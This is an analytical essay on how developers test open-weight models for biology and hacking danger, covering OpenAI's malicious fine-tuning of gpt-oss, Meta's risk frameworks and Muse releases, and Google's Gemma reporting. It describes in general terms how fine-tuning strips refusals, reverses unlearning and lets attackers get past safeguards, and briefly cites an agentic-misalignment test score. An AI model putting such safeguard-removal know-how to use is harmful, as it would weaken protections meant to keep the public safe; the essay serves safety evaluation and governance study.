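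Despite these gaps, the test was demanding. OpenAI used the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models, run by people who knew gpt-oss well. Very few attackers in 2025 could have matched that, and most of those who could would have worked for other leading AI companies or for governments. A terrorist group or criminal gang would probably have got less out of the model than OpenAI did. Several different methods also failed to improve the hacking score, which is some evidence that no easy gain was available, though the same team tried all of them and may have had the same blind spots each time.

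The study would also have caught some dangerous models that would have passed a test of the published version. If gpt-oss's refusals had been masking expert-level troubleshooting skills, the scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench should have revealed them. OpenAI had also reached an unwelcome conclusion a few weeks earlier, when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as High capability in biology. That makes it harder to argue that its biology tests are set up so that every model passes. But OpenAI could still sell a hosted product with extra safeguards, so the decision was less damaging to the company than the same finding about gpt-oss would have been.

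The study is good evidence about what most attackers could have done with gpt-oss in the months after its release, but much weaker evidence about what they could do several years later. By then, attackers will be able to train the same weights with better methods, cheaper chips and help from stronger models. OpenAI itself used o3 to produce some of the biology training material, and a later attacker can do the same with the best model available.

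### The danger OpenAI did not train for

OpenAI's safety policy tracks a third danger, AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on its own successors. A model reaches High capability in this category if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss to improve this ability. They argue that the model was nowhere near the threshold and that a little more training would be unlikely to change much, because it had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks.

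OpenAI did test the released version and the version without refusals on tasks such as fixing faults in real software and reproducing published AI research. It reports that o3 and o4-mini scored higher on all of these tests, although gpt-oss was only two points behind o4-mini on the one where the model has to reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own engineers.

The decision seems reasonable, and the hacking results support it. There too, the model had already had a lot of general training, and specialised training added very little. Still, the researchers only inferred that fine-tuning would not help with self-improvement, whereas they tested its effect in biology and hacking.

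### What outsiders can check and what they can't

Because the weights are public, outsiders can test part of the study themselves. They can remove the model's refusals and check whether it keeps its abilities, train it on the public biology datasets the paper names, and run it on public hacking challenges. They can also dispute the paper's description of the attacker, which is clear enough for METR and others to point out who it leaves out.

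OpenAI has not released the harmful versions of the model, its training system, its private datasets or the details of the procedure. It has also not published the questions in the tacit-knowledge test, and TroubleshootingBench depends on procedures that are not available online. Besides the risk of helping attackers, a good reason to keep test questions private is that later models may learn the answers in training if the questions are online, and the test then loses its value.

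As a result, outsiders can more easily refute the study than confirm it. If an independent team trained gpt-oss to find errors in laboratory procedures as well as experts do, that would show that OpenAI had underestimated the model. If the team failed, OpenAI's estimate could still be too low, because the team would probably have had less computing power and a worse training system than OpenAI. To verify the original results, outsiders would need the harmful versions or the private tests, which only OpenAI can provide.

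Wallace and colleagues changed their abstract between the two versions of the paper. In August 2025, they wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the ICLR 2026 version, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited. Outsiders have to take the earlier statement about OpenAI's decision on trust, but they can look for evidence against the later claim about the release's effects.

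## How Meta rates its open models

OpenAI's study covered a single release, whereas Meta has published a long series of open-weight models. Meta now has written rules for rating them, but it had published none when Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. At that time, its main evidence on serious misuse came from two human uplift trials described in its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

For the hacking trial, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them with experience in offensive security. They attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Neither the experts nor the novices got significantly further with the model. In the other trial, pairs of people with low or moderate skill had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, from obtaining the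 agent to delivering it. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama with search and coding tools. Specialists scored the plans, and Meta again found no significant improvement from using Llama.

Everyone in the hacking trial worked first without the model and then with it, so practice should have made the model look more helpful than it was. That makes the lack of improvement more convincing. But with 31 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The trials also didn't show what attackers could do after training the model further, a gap that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI later criticised.

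### The first framework and Llama 4

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, Meta identifies threat scenarios, or chains of events that could cause it, and then the abilities a model would need to make a difference.

Meta rated a model "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk. It rated a model "high" if the model gave significant help without making the scenario possible, and "moderate" if the model gave no significant help. Meta would stop developing a critical model, hold back a high-risk one until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and release a moderate one. A leadership team made the final decision, but the document did not list its members.

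Two months later, Meta released Llama 4 and concluded in the model card that the models would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It described its tests for weapons and hacking in a few paragraphs, without scores, so outsiders could see almost none of the evidence.

Meta did publish scores for general ability, but some were misleading. According to Fortune (2026), the company later admitted that the misleading scores came from specialised, unreleased versions that did better than the one users received. These were not risk tests, but the episode is a good reason to check which version a score describes.

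### What Meta changed in April 2026

The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first framework in April 2026, lists new instructions for each level.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (now "moderate or lower") | Release | Deploy |

Despite their more permissive wording, the new instructions change little for high-risk models, because the old rules also allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk. The change in definitions matters more. Hardly any model could meet the old "uniquely enable" test while other routes to an attack existed. The main standard for both upper levels is now whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome, so more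 models should reach those levels.

Meta now sets numerical thresholds for some risks. In cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking puzzles and allows the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and can stop testing. A model that reaches 75 per cent in any category is provisionally rated high until Meta has tested it on realistic tasks. It would keep that rating if, for example, it broke into a simulated company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

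Under the new framework, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, demand more safeguards or ask for more tests. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, supervises the Director and also runs the laboratory that builds the models. Employees can report breaches anonymously, but the reports go to an internal governance team and to the same two officials, so a complaint that they approved a dangerous model would reach the people responsible. The board oversees compliance, but the framework gives no outsider a vote.

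Meta does not set a lower threshold for open-weight models. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's post introducing the framework, presents applying the same standards to open and closed releases as an advantage. The tests differ, however. Meta assumes that an attacker can only send prompts to a hosted model but can also further train an open-weight one. For open-weight models, Meta itself therefore says it will train the model in the dangerous subject and estimate the upper limit of its abilities. This is close to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning and would fill the main gap in the Llama trials.

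But the framework covers only what Meta calls "Frontier AI". A model qualifies if its training took at least 10^26 computing operations, or if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also qualifies if it is likely to equal a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. An open model somewhat weaker than Meta's best hosted one can meet none of these criteria, and then Meta does not have to do the extra tests.

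### Muse Glimmer's inferred ratings

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. The model has 30 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a powerful home computer. Meta produced it by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, in this case Muse Spark.

Meta states in its model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, that Glimmer is not Frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still rated it, "as a matter of prudence", and gave it moderate or lower ratings for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It tested Glimmer for the chemical and biological weapons rating. It marks the other two as "inferred", on the grounds that Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same ratings in those areas.

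Meta could not have inferred the chemical and biological rating in this way, because it had rated Muse Spark 1.0 high in that area before safeguards, and a model weaker than a high-risk one may still be high-risk. The table compares the Meta models' scores, in per cent, with those of two open-weight models from other companies. MBCT, HPCT and VCT are SecureBio's tests of molecular biology, human pathogens and virology, and WMDP is a set of questions on knowledge related to weapons.

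| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| HPCT | 52.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| VCT | 37.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

(OpenAI's ProtocolQA scores came from a short-answer version, so they may not be comparable with these.)

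Meta concludes that Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight ones, and so is unlikely to enable new threats. The scores support this argument about marginal risk, but they don't show that Glimmer is below the threshold, because Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about as well as Muse Spark 1.0, which Meta considered high-risk without safeguards.

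Another set of tests, on the obstacles that would otherwise stop a real attacker, would provide better evidence. Meta reports that these also put Glimmer at moderate or lower, but the model card does not include the scores.

The inferred ratings need a different kind of check. If Muse Spark 1.0 can't carry out a serious cyberattack and Glimmer is worse at every skill involved, Glimmer can't carry it out either. But anyone who downloads Glimmer can train it further, and it might then succeed.

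The framework did not require Meta to fine-tune Muse Spark 1.0 for hacking, because Meta was not publishing its weights. A rating for a hosted model mainly concerns what people can do with prompts and tools. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model becomes dangerous at 70 points on a hacking test, and that Muse Spark scores 60 and Glimmer 50. If fine-tuning adds 25 points, an attacker could raise Glimmer's score to 75. Meta would be right that Glimmer was weaker than Muse Spark, but the rating it inferred from that would be wrong.

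The inference would be much safer if Meta had also fine-tuned Muse Spark for hacking and the model had stayed below 70. Even then, Meta would have to assume that the smaller model could not overtake the larger one after similar training.

Fine-tuning Glimmer takes little hardware. Hugging Face lists one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory as the practical minimum for a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Changing all the weights takes eight such chips. The model card has no results for any version that Meta fine-tuned for hacking or biology.

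Muse Spark 1.0 may also have been close to the high level in cybersecurity. Meta could not rule out that its successor, version 1.1, released three months later, had reached that level. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles, the score rose from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent. But Meta's own development work goes far beyond what most attackers could do, and Glimmer starts from a lower level. It is also reassuring that when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, the model's score barely improved. Glimmer's cyber rating is therefore probably right for ordinary attackers, but Meta could have tested the model directly at little cost.

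The loss-of-control rating is harder to infer, because it depends partly on how a model tends to behave, and a weaker model is not always better behaved. On the Agentic Misalignment test, where lower scores are better, Muse Spark 1.0 scored 47.7 per cent and the more capable version 1.1 scored 1.1 per cent. Under its framework, however, Meta considers ability first. If a model can't do certain fairly simple tasks, such as software work that would take a professional two hours, Meta rates it moderate or lower however it behaves. The inference about Glimmer therefore holds if Muse Spark 1.0 failed those tasks. If Muse Spark 1.0 passed them and earned its rating through acceptable behaviour, Meta needed to test Glimmer's behaviour as well.

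### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed product in April 2026. In July, the company began letting outside developers connect version 1.1 to their own software. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the model without external safeguards, the complete hosted system, and a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse.

Meta rated version 1.1 without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model could substantially help both small groups with limited skill and well-resourced experts. Most of the report's summaries say Meta "cannot rule out" a high rating for cybersecurity, but one passage says the model had shown abilities at that level. Meta rated the risk that remained after safeguards as moderate or lower in every area.

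The cyber finding looks cautious. Version 1.1 solved most of the hacking puzzles but scored only 0.5 per cent on CyScenarioBench, another of Meta's cyber tests, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 26 per cent. A company that wanted to avoid a "high" rating could have given more weight to that low score.

The safeguards are mainly refusals and monitoring. On BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions, version 1.1 refused or answered safely 97.7 per cent of the time. The framework's example of an acceptable result is at least 80 per cent, or 40 per cent when the tester uses typical tricks to get around refusals. Meta also tries to deter persistent abusers and looks for suspicious patterns in users' requests over long periods. It keeps some details secret so that attackers can't use them.

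If Meta published the weights of version 1.1, anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the monitoring or any external filter. They could also train away the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Commercial hosts could add their own filters and monitoring, but an attacker could avoid those hosts.

Filtering the training data would do more to limit someone who downloads the model, and Meta lists it among its protections for Muse Spark. However, developers filter data before training, so the model that Meta rated high had presumably already been trained on filtered data, and filtering can't explain the drop from high to moderate. Anyone who could remove the refusals would have roughly that high-risk model. On that evidence, the framework would not allow Meta to publish version 1.1 unless Meta found safeguards that survived further training.

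### The release of Muse Spark 1.2

In August 2026 Meta promised to publish the weights of version 1.2. By early September it had also released version 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

On 15 October Meta released version 1.2 as promised, renaming it Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

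Meta gave this version extra safety training because users can modify an open-weight model and run it on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). Mint also reports that the model met Meta's release criteria, which come from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The April framework has a different name, so Mint may have got the name wrong or Meta may have written a new framework.

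Extra safety training is weak evidence that the release is safe. It may make refusals more reliable for ordinary users and harder to remove, but such defences did not last long in the tests Casper and colleagues reviewed. Meta also made further training convenient. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes ready-made support for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI mainly used to remove refusals from gpt-oss. Honest developers need these tools to adapt the model, but attackers can use them too.

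The model's size gives some protection, since training 816 billion parameters takes far more equipment than training Glimmer. But a well-funded group could rent the equipment and share the result.

Version 1.2 is presumably at least about as capable as version 1.1. To publish it under the April rules, Meta would therefore need to find either that the model stayed below the high level after Meta had removed its refusals and trained it in biology and hacking, or that its safeguards withstood a serious attempt to train them away. Neither finding appears in Mint's account. The April framework requires Meta to update its published risk report when a hosted model becomes open, and outsiders should look there for the scores of a fine-tuned version.

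### Meta's case for publishing

Meta does not claim that every model should be open. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. Muse Wonder, which is more advanced than Muse Spark Open, remains closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced models, for security and performance reasons.

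Meta argues that open weights let the wider community inspect the models it publishes and find faults that the company missed. Zuckerberg argues more broadly in his August essay that a balance of power is "the foundation of safety". If he is right, keeping powerful models in a few companies' hands is also dangerous, and an assessment that counts only the risks of release is incomplete. But his argument is about who should have powerful AI, and it gives no reason to think that a particular model is below Meta's threshold.

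The more serious criticism of Meta is about its method, not its motives. Meta uses the same levels for open and hosted models, whereas Tse and colleagues call for a lower threshold for open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, whose writer calls himself a cynic, suggests that Zuckerberg wrote the essay because other AI leaders publish long essays and he wants to be in the conversation. Even if he did, his motive has no bearing on the test results.

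Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, which also makes it harder to argue that the release adds no risk. The more the model improves on what people could already download, the weaker that argument is. Meta could reply that Chinese open-weight models are just as capable, but it would have to show that they are as capable in biology and hacking in particular.

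Meta had little to gain by rating its own model high-risk before safeguards, so outsiders have good reason to believe that finding. They should be more sceptical when Meta lowers the rating to moderate, because the lower rating allows the release.

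## Testing only the released version: Google's Gemma and other open models

Meta's current framework commits it to retraining a frontier open-weight model in dangerous subjects before rating its risk. But Google's technical reports on Gemma, its family of open-weight models, describe tests only of the versions that users receive. In August 2026, Google announced that Gemma had reached one billion downloads (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*).

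### Three generations of Gemma

For Gemma 2, Google tested four abilities that it linked to extreme risks: hacking, finding flaws in code, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, and self-proliferation (spreading without human help). The technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives figures for hacking. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded at 34 of 76 tasks in one set, 1 of 13 in another and none of 13 in the hardest.

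Google also published scores for toxic and biased text, including some that had got worse, which let outsiders judge whether the decline mattered. On RealToxicity, where lower is better, the smallest Gemma 2 model scored 8.16, while a Gemma 1.1 model of about the same size had scored 7.03.

Google published less about Gemma 3 in March 2025. Human raters checked the model's answers to many hostile questions, and Google called the rate of rule-breaking answers "significantly low" but did not publish the figure. It also tested CBRN knowledge, using its own multiple-choice questions for everything except chemistry, and concluded that the model's knowledge was "low", again without giving a score. Google explains in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that it chose a "streamlined" set of tests and kept in-depth ones for models that might pose a heightened risk. It argues that thoroughly testing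 a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. It also expected Gemma 3 to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available.

Google added that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use of Gemma. That is weak evidence, since downloaded copies of the model send no usage data to Google and attackers are unlikely to report their own misuse.

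Google published the weights of Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), and the technical report followed in July. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that the model underwent "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". It reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and "minimal policy violations" at every model size. It gives no figures for these claims, and no results on CBRN knowledge, hacking or any other dangerous ability.

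| Results in the technical report | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Scores on public tests | "Significantly low" violations, no figure | "Minimal" violations, no figure |
| CBRN knowledge | Tested | "Low", no score | None |
| Hacking | Scores on three sets of tasks | None | None |
| Model altered by Google to simulate misuse | None | None | None |

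Over the same period the models became much more capable. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 42.4 per cent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and the largest Gemma 4 model scored 84.3 per cent. The score on Terminal Bench Hard, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 4 to 36. Google had tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge because the model was better at science than its predecessor. By that reasoning, a CBRN result mattered more for Gemma 4.

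Google may well have run the test and left the result out of the technical report. But an outsider can learn more about Gemma 4's biology capabilities from Meta, which used the model as a comparison for Muse Glimmer. On SecureBio's three tests in that comparison, Gemma 4 came within about six points of Muse Spark 1.0, a model Meta had rated high-risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards. These scores make the missing result harder to excuse, but they don't show that Gemma 4 is high-risk, because Meta didn't base its rating on those three tests alone.

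Google publishes far more about its hosted Gemini models. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its danger thresholds for CBRN, hacking, AI research or deception. It also reported a significant increase in the help the model could give with cyberattacks, and promised to test more often in response. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, CBRN and independent external testing.

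That report has 217 pages, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger thezvi. He found many of its scores impossible to interpret and suspected Google of choosing comparisons that flattered the model. The Gemma 4 report has no safety scores for readers to assess. If Google did put Gemma 4 through the same evaluations as Gemini, it already has results that it could publish.

### What the usual scores can show

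A violation rate is the share of test questions that a model answers in a way that breaks the developer's rules. The rate for the released model is useful because most people never alter the model they use. Even so, a low rate can make the unaltered model seem safer than it is. If a model breaks the rules in 2 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time when given ten attempts.

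The rate reveals much less about a model that someone has retrained, because it doesn't show whether the original model lacked dangerous knowledge or only refused to share it. Google was right to test Gemma 4 without safety filters, but the model had still been trained to refuse, and further training can remove those refusals almost completely, as it did with gpt-oss. Some developers try instead to make a model "unlearn" dangerous material, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this.

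Multiple-choice questions come closer to measuring what a model knows, if it answers them. But with four options per question, a model that knows nothing will get about 25 per cent by guessing, and one that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 40 per cent. A reader told only that Gemma 3's knowledge was "low" can't tell how far above chance it scored, or how its score compared with that of an expert or another model.

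A low score is evidence that a model has not memorised much about a subject, and a small amount of fine-tuning may not be enough to teach the model that subject. However, an attacker can supply the knowledge while using the model. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filtered information about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model could still answer questions about these threats when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. A closed-book test would have missed this. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can plan an experiment or work out why one failed.

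A high score is more informative about an open-weight model because it shows that the knowledge is in the weights, where anyone who removes the refusals can use it.

Further training can also give a model skills that its original scores don't measure. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a model built on Gemma 4 to predict how cells respond to drugs. This use is benign and doesn't show that Gemma 4 could learn to help make weapons, but it is a good reason not to assume that further-trained versions can do no more than the original.

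Casper and colleagues add that relying on tests of the unaltered model gives developers a bad incentive. A company can improve its results with superficial safeguards that disappear as soon as someone retrains the model. It would get much less credit for filtering its training data, which is harder but may have effects that survive retraining.

### How Google's framework treats open weights

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", which are capability thresholds for severe harm. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

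Google promises a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For non-frontier models, it "may" do a preliminary check to see whether they need a full assessment. The check uses information such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores. If Google classes a Gemma model as non-frontier, it can comply with the framework without testing the model for any dangerous ability.

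Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level for misuse. Normally it must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it must protect the weights well enough against theft. It can waive the protection against theft if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. Open-weight releases need some exception of this kind, because guarding weights against theft is pointless if the company is about to publish them.

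The requirement to reduce the risk still applies to an open release, but it is hard to see how Google would meet it with safeguards. The safeguards it gives as examples include monitoring, account moderation and user verification, which all depend on hosting the model. Google acknowledges that releasing the weights may allow people to remove any safeguards, including those trained into the model. The remaining option is comparison with other public models, because Google considers the added risk of a release likely to be low if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google could therefore approve the release of an open model above the critical level on that ground alone.

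The framework does not set a lower threshold for open weights or require Google to fine-tune a model for harmful uses before releasing it. Google says it seeks to use appropriate tools, computing power and "other augmentations" in its tests, which could include such fine-tuning but need not. In a note on AI research, it recognises that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than Google does, so its evaluations should be conservative. That is a good argument for testing Gemma after tampering with it, since its users have the weights and as much time as they like.

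Much therefore depends on who makes these judgments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new thresholds but finds that the section on governance lacks detail. Google does not explain in that section who can block a release or what happens when its own teams disagree.

In August 2026 Google was also moving 90 people who assess its models for CBRN and other risks from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Several of them worried about losing independence and access to the developers, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Quartz. Helen King, who leads the team, said that its work, size and access would not change. Leaving the laboratory that builds the models should in principle make the assessors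 more independent, but their new division also has an interest in favourable assessments because it has to defend Google's products to governments.

### How other developers report

Google is not unusual. In late 2025 Casper and colleagues examined what popular open-weight developers had written about safety. They selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released general-purpose models that year, and took each one's most downloaded 2025 model. They also included image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes.

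For each model, they recorded how much its technical report or model card included about five kinds of safeguard: filtering of training data, training to resist tampering, tampering evaluations, release in stages, and methods for tracing copies. They classified the coverage of each as no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

Developers wrote at least a sentence about data filtering for six of the ten general-purpose models. Only gpt-oss's developer wrote anything about tampering evaluations, and none wrote about the other three safeguards. Google wrote one to three sentences on filtering for Gemma 3, as did Alibaba for Qwen3, but neither mentioned the other four safeguards. DeepSeek mentioned none of the five for DeepSeek-R1. As far as the researchers knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial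 fine-tuning tests before release.

The survey measured the length of the documentation, not its quality, so a developer could be rated "paragraph" for describing a filter that didn't work. Casper and colleagues also warn that "no mention" does not mean a company did nothing. Because they chose models by downloads, a company's entry may not be for its most capable model. The figures therefore can't be used to rank companies by model safety, but they do show how little the public could check, which matters more when deciding whether to believe a report of low risk.

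The survey stops in October 2025, and practice has changed since then. Z.AI did not mention staged release for GLM-4.5 but released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Meta's risk report for Muse Spark Open could be a second published example of adversarial fine-tuning tests. Neither the technical report for Gemma 4 nor the model card for Muse Glimmer includes such tests.

DeepSeek and Alibaba may report more in 2026 than they did in 2025, and the survey doesn't include Moonshot or the French developer Mistral. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published technical reports on new models in 2026, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Omni. A fair comparison of the four companies would require checking the documents for each new model, including any separate safety report. The most useful details would be whether the company tested a version without refusals, trained that version for harmful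 tasks, and published the scores.

These companies' tests also matter to their competitors. When Google argued that Gemma 3 would add almost nothing to the risk from larger open models, the models already available included DeepSeek-R1, whose documentation had no tampering evaluation. Gemma 3 may have added little. But if each developer justifies its release by comparing it with another company's model, and nobody measures what attackers could make of that model, the comparison doesn't show the total risk.

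### When lighter testing is enough

Testing every model as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss would be wasteful. Developers publish many small models, including several sizes of the same one, and few people can run a serious biology assessment. If they spend a month on a model that can barely answer undergraduate questions, they have a month less for one that might be dangerous. Google's rule that a test of a stronger model can cover weaker ones is therefore sensible, but only under certain conditions.

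A stronger model's test results can offer reassurance about a weaker open model only if the stronger model passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was below all of Google's critical levels, which is some reassurance about a much weaker Gemma model. Gemini 4 Argon can't provide the same reassurance about a future Gemma because, according to thezvi, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached some of its thresholds.

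The comparison must also account for fine-tuning by people who download the model, as the case of Muse Glimmer showed. The gap between the two models has to be in the relevant skill, because a model that is poor at mathematics can still be good at virology.

A model's size is a bad substitute for measuring that gap. The smallest Gemma 4 model, with an effective size of 2.3 billion parameters, scores 43.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 released a year earlier. On Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the largest Gemma 4 model was level with Kimi K2.5 Thinking in June 2026, although Kimi has about 30 times as many parameters. Arena measures people's preferences rather than a model's dangers, but the result makes it difficult to treat Gemma 4 as a minor model.

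A small model may also be more useful to an attacker than a large one with the same abilities, which a comparison of test scores alone would not show. The weights of the largest Gemma 4 model compress to about 19 gigabytes, so a person could run it privately on a good home computer. Running a model with a trillion parameters would usually require renting equipment, which costs more and leaves records.

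Google's defence was fairly strong for Gemma 3, which was weak at science and almost useless at the command line. It is also reasonable for the smallest Gemma 4 model, but hard to accept for the largest without at least a CBRN score.

Lighter testing can also go beyond the released version. Google could remove Gemma's refusals and give it a web browser, the two steps that helped most in OpenAI's biology tests. It could then repeat the multiple-choice questions, add a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and publish the scores. These tests would still fall short of a worst case, but they would catch a model whose refusals hid dangerous knowledge, for a small fraction of what OpenAI spent.

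## How the developer decides that a result is low enough

Even after testing a model well, the developer has to decide whether the scores are low enough to publish the weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared a maliciously fine-tuned version of it with o3, OpenAI's own hosted model, to judge absolute risk. It also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models to judge marginal risk.

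The developer alone decides whether a result is low enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group reviewed the gpt-oss tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

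That verdict concerns only "severe harm", which is what OpenAI designed the framework for. OpenAI defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### The argument from o3

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and that o3 was below High. If both claims are true, gpt-oss was below High too.

The evidence that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is fairly good, although the two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI also set up the comparison cautiously. It gave gpt-oss extra biology training but only removed o3's refusals, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to o3.

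The claim that o3 was below High depends much more on OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI's system card for o3 reports that the Safety Advisory Group found the model below High in all three areas the company tracks. Yet o3 had scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, as METR pointed out in its review of the gpt-oss study. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Stein-Perlman (2025) quotes that statement in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* and objects that OpenAI never explained how it knew that o3 was still below High.

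OpenAI may have been right that the results were low enough. Written tests cover only part of the work of making a weapon, and a model can outscore biologists on them without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. But someone who saw only the scores could reasonably have concluded the opposite.

In cybersecurity, the claim about o3 has some outside support. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 before its release. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. According to OpenAI's summary, Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

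OpenAI could also have withdrawn o3 if it had proved more dangerous than expected, so a safety margin that was acceptable for o3 may have been too small for gpt-oss.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated a 35 per cent chance that o3 met the High threshold and a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss did. His estimates show how much the judgement about gpt-oss depends on o3. If he is right, proof that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 would establish only that gpt-oss had at least a 65 per cent chance of being below High. If gpt-oss could be High only if o3 was too, his estimates also imply about a 71 per cent chance (25 ÷ 35) that gpt-oss was High if o3 was. These are one researcher's guesses, but OpenAI has not published any probabilities of its own.

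Some people who replied to Greenblatt thought he had overrated gpt-oss. One argued that OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on well-known tests, that it did worse on unusual or private ones, and that it invented facts so often that it posed almost no risk. OpenAI's own figures partly support this. On a set of questions about people, without a browser, gpt-oss-120b gave false answers 49 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for o4-mini. A novice who can't recognise a false instruction would find such a model less useful than its biology scores suggest, although a browser should reduce the number of false answers. Greenblatt accepted that the model might be weaker than it looked. Someone with laboratory experience replied that the tests can't settle the matter either way because they don't measure manual skills, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample.

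### Why ProtocolQA mattered so much

ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find mistakes in published laboratory procedures, was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 did not beat the experts. METR therefore thought it could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High.

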